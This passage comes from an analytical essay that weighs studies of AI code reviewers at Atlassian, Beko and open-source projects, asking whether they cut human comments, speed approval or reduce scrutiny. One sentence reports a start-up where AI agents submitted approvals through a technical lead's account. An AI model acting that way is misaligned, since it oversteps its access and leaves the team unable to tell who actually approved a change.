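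The 77-week series avoids this problem because it includes every pull request, with or without AI comments. But it has no control group. Suppose comments had been falling by 0.02 a week throughout, from 5.0 at the start. The midpoints of the two periods are about 39 weeks apart, so the later average would be nearly 0.8 lower even if Rovo Dev had no effect. A regression can adjust for a steady trend like this, but not for another change that happened at about the same time as the tool's introduction.

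Other changes could plausibly explain a fall in human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a general decline in human comments in open-source AI projects. Reviewers' workloads may also have grown. Atlassian says its developers were producing code and pull requests faster than ever while the number of senior engineers able to review them stayed fixed. If each senior engineer has more pull requests to review, comments per pull request can fall even if an AI reviewer has no effect.

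Both analyses found that human comments fell after Rovo Dev arrived. Because the analyses have different weaknesses, their agreement makes a real decline more likely, but how much Rovo Dev contributed to it remains uncertain.

### How much of the fall is duplication

According to the relief account, human reviewers write fewer comments because the AI has already pointed out problems such as typos. An offline test in the same paper allows an estimate of how much of the fall this could explain.

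Tantithamthavorn and colleagues had Rovo Dev review 1,468 past pull requests that had received 2,894 substantial human comments. They counted an AI comment as matching a human one if it was in the same file and within ten lines of it, and a second language model judged that the two meant much the same. After filtering, 4% of the AI's comments matched and 40% didn't.

These shares add up to only 44%, apparently because they are shares of everything the model drafted, including the 56% that the filters discarded. If so, about 9% of the surviving comments (4 of every 44) matched a human one.

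In everyday use, Rovo Dev posted an average of 2.1 comments per pull request. The number that repeated something a person would have said is therefore about

2.1 × 0.04 ≈ 0.08

if the 4% refers to posted comments, and

2.1 × 0.09 ≈ 0.19

if it refers to drafts. The gap between the two groups is 4.45 − 2.87 = 1.58 human comments. Direct duplication thus explains roughly 0.1 to 0.2 of the 1.58 missing comments, or between 5% and 12%.

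This estimate may be too high. The paper reports over 54,000 AI comments in total, or about 1.2 for each of the 43,633 pull requests in the comparison, well below 2.1. The estimate could also be too low, because the matching was strict, and an AI comment can make a human one unnecessary even if the two are worded differently or are further apart in the file. Even if the true number of matches were three times as high, duplication would explain only about a third of the gap.

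Other studies have found similarly little overlap. For *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) read 739 human comments from open-source Java and Python projects and found 447 that recommended an improvement to the code. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to review the same files. It made about 2.4 times as many suggestions as the human reviewers, but these covered only 10% of the improvements the reviewers had recommended. Showing the model more of each pull request reduced the overlap further, so the low figure wasn't due to the model seeing too little of the code.

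This result allows a second estimate, starting from the human side. If Atlassian's reviewers resemble the ones in that sample, about 60% of their 4.45 comments recommend an improvement, and an AI reviewer would also raise a tenth of those. Removing the duplicates would save

4.45 × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.27

comments, or 17% of the gap. This is more than the first estimate, but it still leaves most of the fall unexplained.

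Crupi and colleagues checked a sample of 292 of the AI's other suggestions and judged 40% of them meaningful. They concluded that AI review is useful as an extra check but won't save reviewers time, because people still have to inspect the code themselves and also validate the AI's suggestions.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may well catch more of what people catch. The only test of recent tools, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), examines reviews of the instruction files that projects write for their coding agents. Three AI reviewers with access to the full repository each reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Formatting accounted for 19% of AI comments but under 3% of human ones, while people far more often pointed out that something was missing. The overlap is probably higher on program code, because instruction files are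 written guidance that has no tests to fail and depends heavily on what the team wants.

### What could explain the rest

If duplication accounts for 0.2 or 0.3 missing comments, about 1.3 remain to be explained. Selection and background trends could explain all of these, as the examples above show, but the AI reviewer could also reduce human comments in other ways.

Human reviewers may write fewer comments because pull request authors fix the faults Rovo Dev finds before a colleague looks. In one week in July 2025, developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of Rovo Dev's comments and 44.45% of human comments. At 2.1 Rovo Dev comments per pull request, that is about 0.8 fixes per pull request. If every fix prevented one human comment, fixes would explain half the gap in human comments. The offline test suggests that they explain less, because human reviewers would not have commented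 on most of these faults.

A fix can save more than one human comment, however. A reviewer who points out a missing check may get a question back, answer it, and then confirm the new version. If Atlassian's count includes such exchanges, each duplicate the AI removes could save three or four human comments, and 0.2 would become 0.6 or 0.8. That would noticeably reduce reviewers' work, but the offline test would not detect it because it compares only individual comments.

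People may also respond to an AI comment instead of writing their own. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and 51% said they had endorsed or elaborated on useful AI comments. Someone who gives a comment a thumbs-up has reviewed that part of the code and agreed, but the platform records no new comment.

The remaining explanation is that reviewers may be checking less. A reviewer who skims the files without AI comments will write fewer comments of every kind, including ones the AI would never have made. This explains a large fall in human comments, with little duplication between human and AI comments, better than the AI simply making comments that people would otherwise have made. Some evidence from outside Atlassian also supports it. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, as summarised by Crupi and colleagues, an AI review drew people's attention to the places it pointed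 to and away from other faults. Atlassian's figures don't directly show whether its reviewers check less.

Sorting human comments by type would help show whether AI is relieving reviewers of some work or reviewers are checking less. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, finds that over 95% of AI agents' comments suggest improvements or point out defects. Human reviewers do this too, but they also ask questions to understand the change, discuss testing and share knowledge. Atlassian's published average combines all human comments, so it can't show whether reviewers kept asking questions and explaining things while pointing out fewer defects.

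### Mixed results at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found no general fall in the number of comments human reviewers wrote at Beko, a multinational maker of home appliances. Beko's software division adopted an AI reviewer built on GPT-4 and the open-source tool Qodo PR-Agent. The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments on each pull request. The study covers 4,335 pull requests in three projects, including 1,568 from after the tool was adopted.

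| Project | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Closure time, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 (not significant) | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min |
| 1: online sales portal | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min |
| 2: management platform | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6 h 06 min → 3 h 07 min |
| 3: AI services | 0.50 → 0.49 (not significant) | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min |

Results differed among three projects that adopted the same AI review tool at the same company. In the first, human comments doubled and pull requests took longer to close. In the second, human comments fell by more than three quarters and pull requests closed in half the time. In the third, human comments stayed level but pull requests took 50% longer to close. All three changes in closure time were statistically significant.

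The tool's apparent overall effect depends on how one weights the projects, so the overall averages are less informative than they look. If they are plain averages over all pull requests, they fit the project figures only if the mix of projects changed a great deal. The second project's share of pull requests would have had to fall from about two thirds before the tool arrived to about a fifth afterwards, while the slow third project's share rose from about 5% to 15%. With the earlier mix held constant, human comments would have halved, from 0.31 to about 0.16, and closure time would have fallen to about five hours. With the later mix, comments would have risen from about 0.24 to 0.28, and closure time from about six hours to over eight.

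Beko's reviewers also wrote far fewer comments than Atlassian's to begin with, at 0.31 per pull request compared with more than four. An AI reviewer therefore had few human comments to displace. In the first project, the rise from 0.14 to 0.29 amounts to about one extra comment for every seven pull requests, which could come from a few busy reviewers or a few contentious changes.

The study has no comparison group, and the projects adopted the tool at different times, two in November 2023 and the third in April 2024. Data collection ended in September 2024, so a large part of the period after adoption fell in the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The averages also exclude 7% of pull requests, which the researchers removed as outliers using a threshold based on time to merge.

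At Beko, pull request authors sometimes changed their code after the AI commented but before a colleague did. After the tool was introduced, they made 88 commits (saved sets of changes) in that interval and 69 after a person had commented. Some of the 88 may have been work the author had planned anyway. Because they were spread over 1,568 pull requests, these early changes could have reduced reviewers' work only modestly.

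Cihan and colleagues think pull requests may have taken longer to close because developers were working through the AI's comments. Developers had to label what they did with each comment, and they marked 73.8% as resolved. In a separate survey of 22 developers, one feared that reviewers would stop looking because they would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The fall to 0.08 comments in the second project could mean that this happened, or that the AI had already caught the routine faults and left reviewers nothing to add.

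### Fewer comments per change, as many per reviewer

A more recent study shows how human comments can become sparser without individual reviewers writing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

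Over the period, the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without writing anything stayed at about half. Taken alone, these figures suggest that AI reviewers replaced human ones. He et al. conclude that automated review replaced part of human review.

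But the number of pull requests had also grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. What doubled was the number that the same person approved in silence. Multiplying the growth in volume by the fall in share gives

3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7,

so people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests in total than before, even though the proportion they commented on had almost halved.

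This pattern suggests that reviewers had a limited amount of attention for written feedback and spread it over a growing number of changes. That could explain the pattern even if AI review didn't reduce their work or lead them to trust the AI too much. Those effects can't be ruled out, though, because the company introduced AI coding and AI review over the same months, and towards the end it let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval. A company in this position would see human comments per pull request fall steeply after adopting an AI reviewer, as Atlassian did, and could mistake a shortage of reviewers for a lighter workload.

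The drop in human comments doesn't seem to be due to the nature of AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than the others.

In public projects, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found about 14% more review comments per pull request after maintainers adopted Copilot's reviewer. It is unclear from their definition of the measure whether the count includes the AI's own comments.

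### Comments under a human name

All these comparisons rely on telling human comments from automated ones, which has become difficult. Newman and colleagues asked 996 developers who use AI for review how they use it. Of these, 23% have AI-written comments posted automatically and unedited, 13% post them unedited by hand, and 39% edit them before posting. Respondents could choose several answers, so the groups overlap. Of everyone in the survey, 69% had seen AI-generated comments from a source other than a review bot on pull requests they were reviewing.

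Besides looking for bot accounts, He and colleagues searched for templated wording and machine-like patterns of activity, and judged doubtful cases by hand. This filtering matters a great deal because review bots wrote about half of all comments at their company. But it could miss AI-written comments that people edited and posted under their own names, since those have no template or bot account to detect.

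Such comments can hide a fall in human effort. Suppose reviewers used to write three comments on each pull request and now write two. If their accounts also post four AI-written comments on every fourth pull request, the recorded average is

2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3,

and the data show no change. The bias would have been smaller at Atlassian and Beko, whose data end in mid-2025 and September 2024, than in a study of a company today. It also makes later rises in "human" comments hard to interpret, because they may come partly from people passing on what a tool produced.

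A person's comment may not be a review of the code. When an AI agent has written the change, people also use comments to give the agent instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) therefore separates non-evaluative comments from the rest when measuring how much people take part in reviewing AI-generated pull requests.

In 2024, Beko's researchers found that two developers appeared to write far more comments than anyone else because software tools had been posting through their accounts. The researchers removed both accounts from the data, including any comments the two developers had written themselves.

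## Whether approval comes faster, and whether speed means less scrutiny

Companies report opposite effects on speed. At Atlassian, median cycle time was 31% lower for pull requests with AI comments, while at Beko the average pull request took over two hours longer to close after the company adopted its GPT-4 reviewer. In public projects, which provide far more data, reviews that an AI agent starts tend to finish sooner, and the person involved often writes only one short comment. It is harder to establish whether that person also looked less closely, partly because much of the evidence on declining scrutiny concerns code that AI wrote, not code that AI reviewed.

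### Review time across three eras

The largest study of timing, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from May 2022 to February 2026. The researchers divided each project's history into three eras, whose dates differ by project. The pre-LLM era ends when a reviewer built on a large language model (LLM) first takes part in a review, and the LLM era ends when an AI agent first does. The agent era includes everything afterwards, even pull requests that no agent reviewed. Of 2,490 active GitHub projects, 207 had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in every era.

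The researchers then grouped these projects by how the share of pull requests with an AI reviewer changed over time. The 8% and 36% participation rates often associated with the study apply only to the group in which that share changed gradually.

| Adoption pattern | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI reviewer (LLM era, agent era) | Review time in days per thousand lines (pre-LLM, LLM, agent era) |
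|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8%, 36% | 8.5, 6.9, 6.0 |
| Rapid adoption of language models | 22% | 91%, 93% | 5.4, 6.0, 5.3 |
| Rapid adoption of agents | 32% | 19%, 76% | 10.4, 7.0, 5.9 |

Review time here is the time from opening a pull request to merging or rejecting it, divided by the size of the change. From the first era to the last, it fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines in the gradual group and by 4.5 days per thousand lines in the projects that adopted agents rapidly. Only these two changes in review time are statistically significant.

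It is hard to credit AI reviewers with all of the speedup, because the projects with the most AI review, those that adopted language models early, didn't speed up. They were the fastest to begin with, and the slower projects caught up with them, which could have happened for many reasons. By the agent era, all three groups took between 5.3 and 6.0 days per thousand lines.

Much of the fall also came before AI reviewers were common enough to cause it. Suppose that the table gives averages, and that in the LLM era AI reviewers cut the time for every pull request they reviewed to zero. If those pull requests were otherwise typical, the overall average would have fallen by

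0.08 × 8.5 ≈ 0.7 days

in the gradual group and by

0.19 × 10.4 ≈ 2.0 days

in the group that later adopted agents rapidly. The recorded falls were 1.6 and 3.4 days. Neither is statistically significant on its own, but each is well over half of the eventual fall, so something other than AI review was probably speeding these projects up already.

Comparing pull requests from the same era removes most of this background trend. The researchers sorted reviews by the order in which people, rule-based bots and AI reviewers commented. In the agent era, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents reached a decision faster than human-only reviews in both groups of projects that had sped up. In the projects that adopted language models early, these reviews were no faster than human-only ones.

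Part of the advantage could come from dividing the wait by the size of the change. A 200-line change decided in two days counts as 10 days per thousand lines, while a 400-line change decided in the same time counts as 5. In the two groups where agent review looked faster, agent-reviewed changes were also more likely than others to exceed 500 lines. In the third group they were less likely to, and the researchers' regression associates agent review with longer delays. The regression includes the change's initial size as a factor, which should remove some of the distortion but may not remove all of it.

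A simpler measure suggests that some of the speedup is real. The researchers also recorded whether a decision took more than two days, regardless of the size of the change. In projects that adopted agents gradually, such a delay was 36% less likely than in human-only reviews when an agent started the review, and 48% less likely when several agents took part. In projects that adopted agents rapidly, the reductions were 26% and 16%. These are still associations. The regression adjusts for the type of change and the author's experience but not for the project, so projects whose maintainers are quick and also like using agents could produce much the same result.

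### Faster averages from skipping human review

Average review time can also fall because fewer changes wait for a person. He and colleagues saw this at the software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many pull requests. They measured each merged pull request's cycle time from its first commit. The 90th percentile, which the slowest tenth exceeded, rose to about 66 hours during 2025 as volume grew, then fell in early 2026.

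The company's average recovered because fewer pull requests went through slow reviews with human-written comments, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the team learned to review faster with AI. The share of merged pull requests that received such a comment fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. Among pull requests that did receive one, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

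*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to let low-risk changes skip the review queue. It estimates how risky each change is, has a language model review the code, runs automatic checks, and can then merge a qualifying change without waiting for a person. The paper reports that this reduces the median time to close by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure presumably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. The system selects changes it considers safe, many of which people would have approved quickly once they got to them. The speedup shows how much of a normal review is spent waiting, but it doesn't measure how carefully people read the changes they still review.

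### One short comment from a person

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* reports that when an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents took over the inspection step in 75% to 95% of cases. They posted a summary of the change, and the human responded with a single short comment. In one example, an agent summarised a bug fix, a person answered, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

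The researchers see this as useful support that saves people some of the discussion, but it is equally consistent with people having stopped checking. Even the example is ambiguous, because the reviewer seems to have tried to reproduce the bug, which takes some effort, but then accepted the change without confirming that it fixed anything.

The researchers observed that the agent wrote about the code and the human wrote little. They use "inspection" for what an agent does when it posts a summary, but a person can inspect the same lines without posting anything. Short exchanges are also common without AI. In the projects that adopted language models early, 61% of human-only reviews in the agent era ended after two turns. The 75% to 95% is higher, but 61% is the baseline to compare it with.

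A review with only one human comment is not necessarily quick. In the LLM era, people wrote just one comment in 75% of reviews in which language models commented repeatedly, but those reviews were no faster than human-only ones, and in one group of projects they were slower.

By contrast, reviews took longer than human-only reviews when a human commented first and a language model joined later. They had a median of four human comments, against two in human-only reviews. The researchers conclude that one comment from a language model seldom settles a pull request and that people have to keep discussing it. This supports the view that AI reviewers add to people's work.

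Another possible explanation is that a discussion's length affects which pattern it falls into, since the researchers assigned each pull request to a pattern by looking at the finished discussion. A long argument between two people gives a language model more opportunities to join than a brief exchange does, and someone who is stuck may ask one for a second opinion. Either would put the longest discussions in this category even if the AI comment had no effect on them. Similarly, if an agent starts the review of a simple change and the human has nothing to add, the discussion is short because there was little to discuss.

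### What the study means by quality

The researchers also report that faster reviews did not bring better review quality. They didn't count defects. They measured quality by six warning signs in the review process, which they call review smells:

- the decision takes more than two days;
- the change exceeds 500 lines;
- reviewers request changes more than three times;
- the description is empty or lacks a link to the issue behind the change;
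- nobody other than the author takes part;
- the same reviewer covers at least half of an author's pull requests.

The last of these, which the researchers call "Review Buddies", accounts for most of the difference between AI and human reviews. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of those involving language models and 53% of those involving agents. In the projects that adopted language models early, its share rose by 26 percentage points between the first two eras, and no other sign rose significantly.

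The sign exists because two colleagues who always review each other's work may stop noticing each other's blind spots. But the study's rule counts an AI reviewer as a reviewer, so if a team sets Copilot to comment on every pull request, every author triggers the sign. Even an author whose ten pull requests went to ten different colleagues would trigger it if Copilot had commented on five of them.

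The regressions support this reading. Before any language model had reviewed pull requests in these projects, those with a rule-based bot were already nearly four times as likely to show the sign in two of the groups, and more than that in the third. A bot that reports test coverage doesn't narrow anyone's perspective, so the sign seems to reflect automation in general.

The concern behind the rule is legitimate, because a single model that reviews everything will probably miss the same kinds of fault everywhere, and a team that relies on it alone would lose the variety that different colleagues bring. Testing for that loss would require counting how many different people, excluding the AI, review each author's work.

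Including AI reviewers also weakens the sign that would be most useful here, lack of review. A pull request shows this sign only if no person or AI other than the author takes part, so the sign doesn't appear when an AI comments and every human ignores the change. The six signs therefore make AI review look worse when the AI is an additional reviewer and better when it replaces a human one.

Over 80% of pull requests showed at least one sign before AI reviewers arrived, so the overall rate had little room to rise. The claim that quality did not improve is correct for these signs, but it is not evidence that more or fewer defects got through.

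### Comments that nobody answers

Replies are another sign of how people respond to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of code, from pull requests closed between 2022 and November 2025. When an AI agent started the conversation, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment, compared with only about half when a person started it about human-written code.

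The gap remains when people and agents make the same kind of comment, so it can't be explained by people asking more questions, which invite answers. When the opening comment pointed out a defect in human-written code, the conversation continued 54% of the time if a person wrote the comment and 17% if an agent did. For suggested improvements, the figures were 39% and 12%.

The researchers take the lack of replies to mean that agents' comments don't prompt people to act. But an author can fix the code without replying. The researchers also checked whether specific code suggestions reached the merged code, and found that 16.6% of the agents' suggestions did, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Authors probably acted on somewhat more than 16.6% of the agents' suggestions, because that figure leaves out cases where an author solved the same problem in a different way.

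Conversations that ended with an agent's comment belonged to rejected pull requests 15.6% of the time, compared with 7.8% for those that ended with a person's. This suggests that unanswered comments aren't mainly a sign of people approving changes with little scrutiny, because they would then be more common in pull requests that merged. The researchers recommend that a person give the final response before a merge. But someone who abandons a change also stops answering comments, which would produce the same difference even if who commented last had no effect.

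People may also leave an AI agent's comment unanswered because no colleague is expecting an acknowledgement. The conversation data doesn't distinguish pull request authors from reviewers among the people who reply, so it provides little evidence of whether the human reviewer read the agent's comment, agreed with it, or checked the rest of the file.

### Growing leniency towards AI-written changes

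*Habituation at the Gate* provides more direct evidence of declining scrutiny. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

When all the reviews are pooled and ordered by how many the reviewer had done before, the reviewers' approval rate rises by 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so if the ordering uses the raw count, the last tenth comes entirely from the most prolific reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's own reviews avoids this problem and gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. By that comparison, 52% of the reviewers became more lenient and 28% became stricter.

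Inline comments fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. But the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. The researchers think that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that people then inspected them less. They call this habituation, meaning that reviewers approve by reflex after many uneventful approvals.

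As evidence, the researchers note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. If reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, the researchers argue, they would have approved more but inspected as closely as before. This argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but a reviewer who reads just as carefully and finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. All four agents with enough data received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure whether their code improved.

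The study does rule out some alternative explanations. The AI-written pull requests didn't get smaller, so they probably didn't get much easier to review. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general. In January, the 728 people who had reviewed both AI-written and human-written changes in the same repositories approved 30.7% of the AI-written changes and 37.8% of the human-written ones. By June, they approved the AI-written changes about ten percentage points more often than the human-written ones.

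Reviewers' own descriptions seem to conflict with this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones and are more likely to withhold approval if they are still uncertain. Both results can be true, since the reviewers in the GitHub data also started out stricter with AI-written changes and relaxed later. The survey also records what people say they do, and they may not notice if a habit formed over dozens of approvals changes what they actually do.

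The study thus provides reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that people check AI-written code less closely as they get used to it. The researchers compared reviews by how much AI-written code the person had already seen. They didn't measure the effect of AI reviewers, since they didn't record whether an AI had commented on a pull request or compare reviews with and without such comments.

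### Why AI authorship and AI review get confused

AI authorship and AI review are easy to confuse because they often occur together. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* uses the same collection of AI-written pull requests as the habituation study and compares them with human-written ones in the same repositories. Among pull requests with any recorded review, an AI reviewer took part in 92% of the AI-written ones and 75% of the human-written ones.

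| | AI-written | Human-written | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI reviewer | 6,283 | 2,730 | 70% |
| Without an AI reviewer | 552 | 920 | 38% |

Comparing the two rows to find the effect of AI review also means comparing mostly AI-written code with mostly human-written code. The exact shares depend on how the researchers assembled the sample, but AI-reviewed code is likely to be more often AI-written wherever teams that let agents write code also let agents review it.

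Agents that write code and agents that review it can have opposite effects on discussion length, so a comparison that doesn't separate them could err in either direction. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, conversations that people started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code. Conversations that agents started were 30.6% shorter than those between people about human-written code. A project that adopted both kinds of agent in the same month might see no change in discussion length and wrongly conclude that neither had an effect.

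Authorship affects speed too, though not consistently. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes at the company took about 20% longer from the first human review to the decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, by contrast, pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed fastest, and most of them closed without any explicit review. The company's reviewers were struggling with a growing queue, whereas many of the open-source changes seem to have been small and easy. Both results concern AI's role in writing changes, but either could be mistaken for an effect of AI reviewers in a dataset that records only whether a team "uses AI". The effect of an AI reviewer may also depend on the author. Xu and colleagues found that pull requests Copilot had reviewed merged at a slightly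 higher rate, but at a rate 21.5% lower if a bot had written them.

The overlap also makes the habituation study harder to interpret. AI reviewers spread quickly during 2025, so a person's later reviews were more likely than their earlier ones to be of pull requests an AI had already commented on. Some of the 22% fall in human comments could come from those AI comments rather than from experience with AI authors.

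The comparison with human-written changes gives some reason to doubt that AI reviewers were the main cause of the rising approvals. AI reviewers took part in 49% of the human-written pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* and 65% of the AI-written ones, yet approval in the habituation study rose only for AI-written changes. But the habituation study compares the two kinds of change only on approvals, so the fall in comments remains unexplained. Separating the effect of AI authorship from that of AI reviewers would require data for the same people on human-written and AI-written changes, each with and without an AI reviewer.

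### What a short approval can reveal

The time from opening to approval is the longest a reviewer can have spent reading an open pull request. In Palvannan and Brown's small study, people needed about seven minutes to inspect a modest pull request. If someone approves a much larger one two minutes after it opens, they can't have read it properly in that time, though they may have seen an earlier draft or worked on it with the author. When approval is slow, this limit isn't useful. Timestamps can't show whether a reviewer spent an hour or thirty seconds reading carefully during the 13.5 hours in the habituation study.

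An approval without comments is even weaker evidence about scrutiny. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals were already normal before AI review, and their share of pull requests hardly changed as AI review spread. Reviewers may now approve silently because they trust the tool or lack time, rather than because they trust a colleague, but the record looks the same in each case.

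*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts a pull request without comments as not reviewed, because the data don't show whether anyone inspected it silently. Even a recorded approval may not reflect a person's decision, since GitHub shows only which account gave it. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a start-up where AI agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account.

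The wording of a short comment can sometimes indicate how carefully a reviewer checked the change. A reviewer could write "Looks good" after any amount of reading, and could repeat a point from the agent's summary after reading only the summary. A remark about something not in the summary, such as a failed attempt to reproduce the bug, is evidence that the reviewer did some checking of their own.

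## Whether AI review adds more work than it removes

An AI reviewer can add work by leaving comments that people have to check and by encouraging more pull requests. The main evidence on the number of pull requests comes from Xu and colleagues at Tilburg University. They conclude that Copilot's reviewer speeds up the merging of human-written changes but increases the overall burden on maintainers. The increase they found is small, though, and could partly reflect when maintainers adopted Copilot.

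### What changed after maintainers adopted Copilot

Xu and colleagues collected about 975,000 pull requests from 3,937 open-source projects written mainly in Python. They counted a maintainer as an adopter from the first time Copilot reviewed a pull request the maintainer was handling. They then compared the 689 adopters with maintainers who never became adopters or had not yet done so.

| Outcome, per maintainer and month | Estimated change after adoption |
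|---|---|
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| of which written by people | +8% |
| of which written by bots | +5% |
| Lines added per human-written pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human-written pull request | −34% |
| Lines added per bot-written pull request | +4% |

The number of human-written pull requests jumped in the first month, returned to its earlier level, and eventually fell below the comparison group's. The number of bot-written pull requests kept rising. Most of these bots follow fixed rules. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they wrote 1.7% of all pull requests.

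The percentages make the extra work sound larger than it was for most maintainers. The researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, to handle months with no activity, so the 10% applies to the count plus one. A maintainer at the sample's average on this log scale reviews about 1.4 pull requests a month, and the estimated increase is a quarter of a pull request a month. For someone who reviews 50 a month, the increase is about five.

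The researchers read the increase as a sign that contributors submit more when they can expect quick, predictable feedback. But they counted the pull requests that a maintainer reviewed, and a maintainer who used Copilot to clear a backlog would produce the same increase. The human-written changes also got smaller. Eight percent more pull requests with 14% fewer added lines in each comes to

1.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.93,

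or about 7% less new human-written code to read. This is a rough figure, and several small changes can take longer to review than one large change of the same total length, because the reviewer has to work out the purpose of each. Still, it gives little support to the idea that human contributors buried the adopters in code.

### Whose comments increased

The 14% rise in comments may not be direct evidence of added work, because the count may include Copilot's own comments. If it does, there was more to read, but maintainers may have written no more than before.

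Copilot could easily have produced the whole increase. At the sample's average, a pull request had about 1.2 comments, and the estimated rise is about 0.3. At Copilot's usual 5.1 comments per review, the tool would have needed to review only

0.3 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 6%

of the adopters' pull requests to account for the rise by itself. If it reviewed more than that, people must have been writing fewer comments than before. The result is compatible with human comments rising, staying level or falling, so it can't decide between the relief and added-work accounts.

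### Why the timing of adoption matters

Difference-in-differences can't remove whatever led a particular maintainer to start using Copilot in a particular month.

Xu and colleagues date adoption from a maintainer's first pull request with a Copilot review, which creates a problem even if nobody had a special reason to adopt. Suppose that every pull request has a 5% chance of being that first one. The chance of adopting is then about 10% in a month with two pull requests and 64% in a month with 20. Adoption will therefore tend to happen in busy months, and the following months will look quieter because they are closer to normal. Human-written pull requests followed this pattern, rising sharply and then quickly falling back. The researchers exclude each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request from the analysis, but the rest of the busy month remains.

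This can't explain why human-written pull requests later fell below the comparison group. That result depends on the earliest adopters, since those who started in December 2025 had only two more months in the data. The lasting rise in bot-written pull requests also needs another explanation. Dependabot, for example, opens a pull request when a package is out of date, whether or not an AI will review it. Bot-written pull requests may have risen because maintainers who turn on one kind of automation turn on others at about the same time.

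The researchers repeated the analysis without project owners' work on their own repositories and got similar results. This eases the concern about owners who both submit and review changes, but doesn't address the one about timing.

In another check, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no measure of adoption with the share of each maintainer's pull requests that Copilot reviewed in a given month. They report the same pattern as before, but the published table contains an error. It marks the coefficient for human-written pull requests as significant at the 1% level, although the coefficient (0.216) is smaller than its standard error (0.234) and is therefore indistinguishable from zero. It also marks the coefficient for bot-written pull requests (0.233, with a standard error of 0.102) as significant at the 1% level, but these figures would make it significant only at the 5% level. Either the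 standard errors or the significance marks are wrong, and until the researchers correct them, this check adds no support for the increase in human-written pull requests.

### Merge speed

Compared with pull requests that Copilot did not review, human-written ones that it reviewed merged at a slightly higher rate (hazard ratio 1.042), and bot-written ones that it reviewed merged at a lower rate (0.785). These figures come from a separate analysis that compares pull requests within the same repository, adjusting for the month. Because this analysis doesn't compare adopters with non-adopters, it is weaker evidence that Copilot caused the difference. Whoever requested a Copilot review may have chosen changes that were likely to merge quickly anyway.

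The comparison group creates a further difficulty because it mixes human-written and bot-written pull requests. Suppose that bots wrote 16% of the unreviewed pull requests, and that bot-written changes always merge at 75% of the human rate, with or without Copilot. The unreviewed group as a whole then merges at about

0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.96

of the human rate. Measured against that group, human-written changes with a Copilot review would have a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.04, and bot-written ones 0.75 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.78. These invented numbers reproduce both published results although Copilot has no effect at all. Comparing reviewed bot changes with unreviewed bot changes, and human with human, would avoid the problem.

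A bias in the other direction makes the unreviewed group look faster. Many pull requests merge within a few hours, and any that merge before someone requests a Copilot review end up in that group.

Xu and colleagues also estimated how the advantage varies with the size of the pull request, without separating human from bot authors. At the average size, reviewed pull requests merged at a rate 15.7% higher than unreviewed ones. The advantage shrinks by about two percent each time the number of added lines doubles. The researchers take this to mean that large changes still need a lot of human attention. They may be right, but the decline is slow. A change ten times the average size would have an advantage of about 8%, which would disappear only at well over 100 times the average. The jump from 4.2% to 15.7% between the two analyses matters more because it shows how strongly the estimate depends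 on what the model adjusts for.

### How often people act on AI comments

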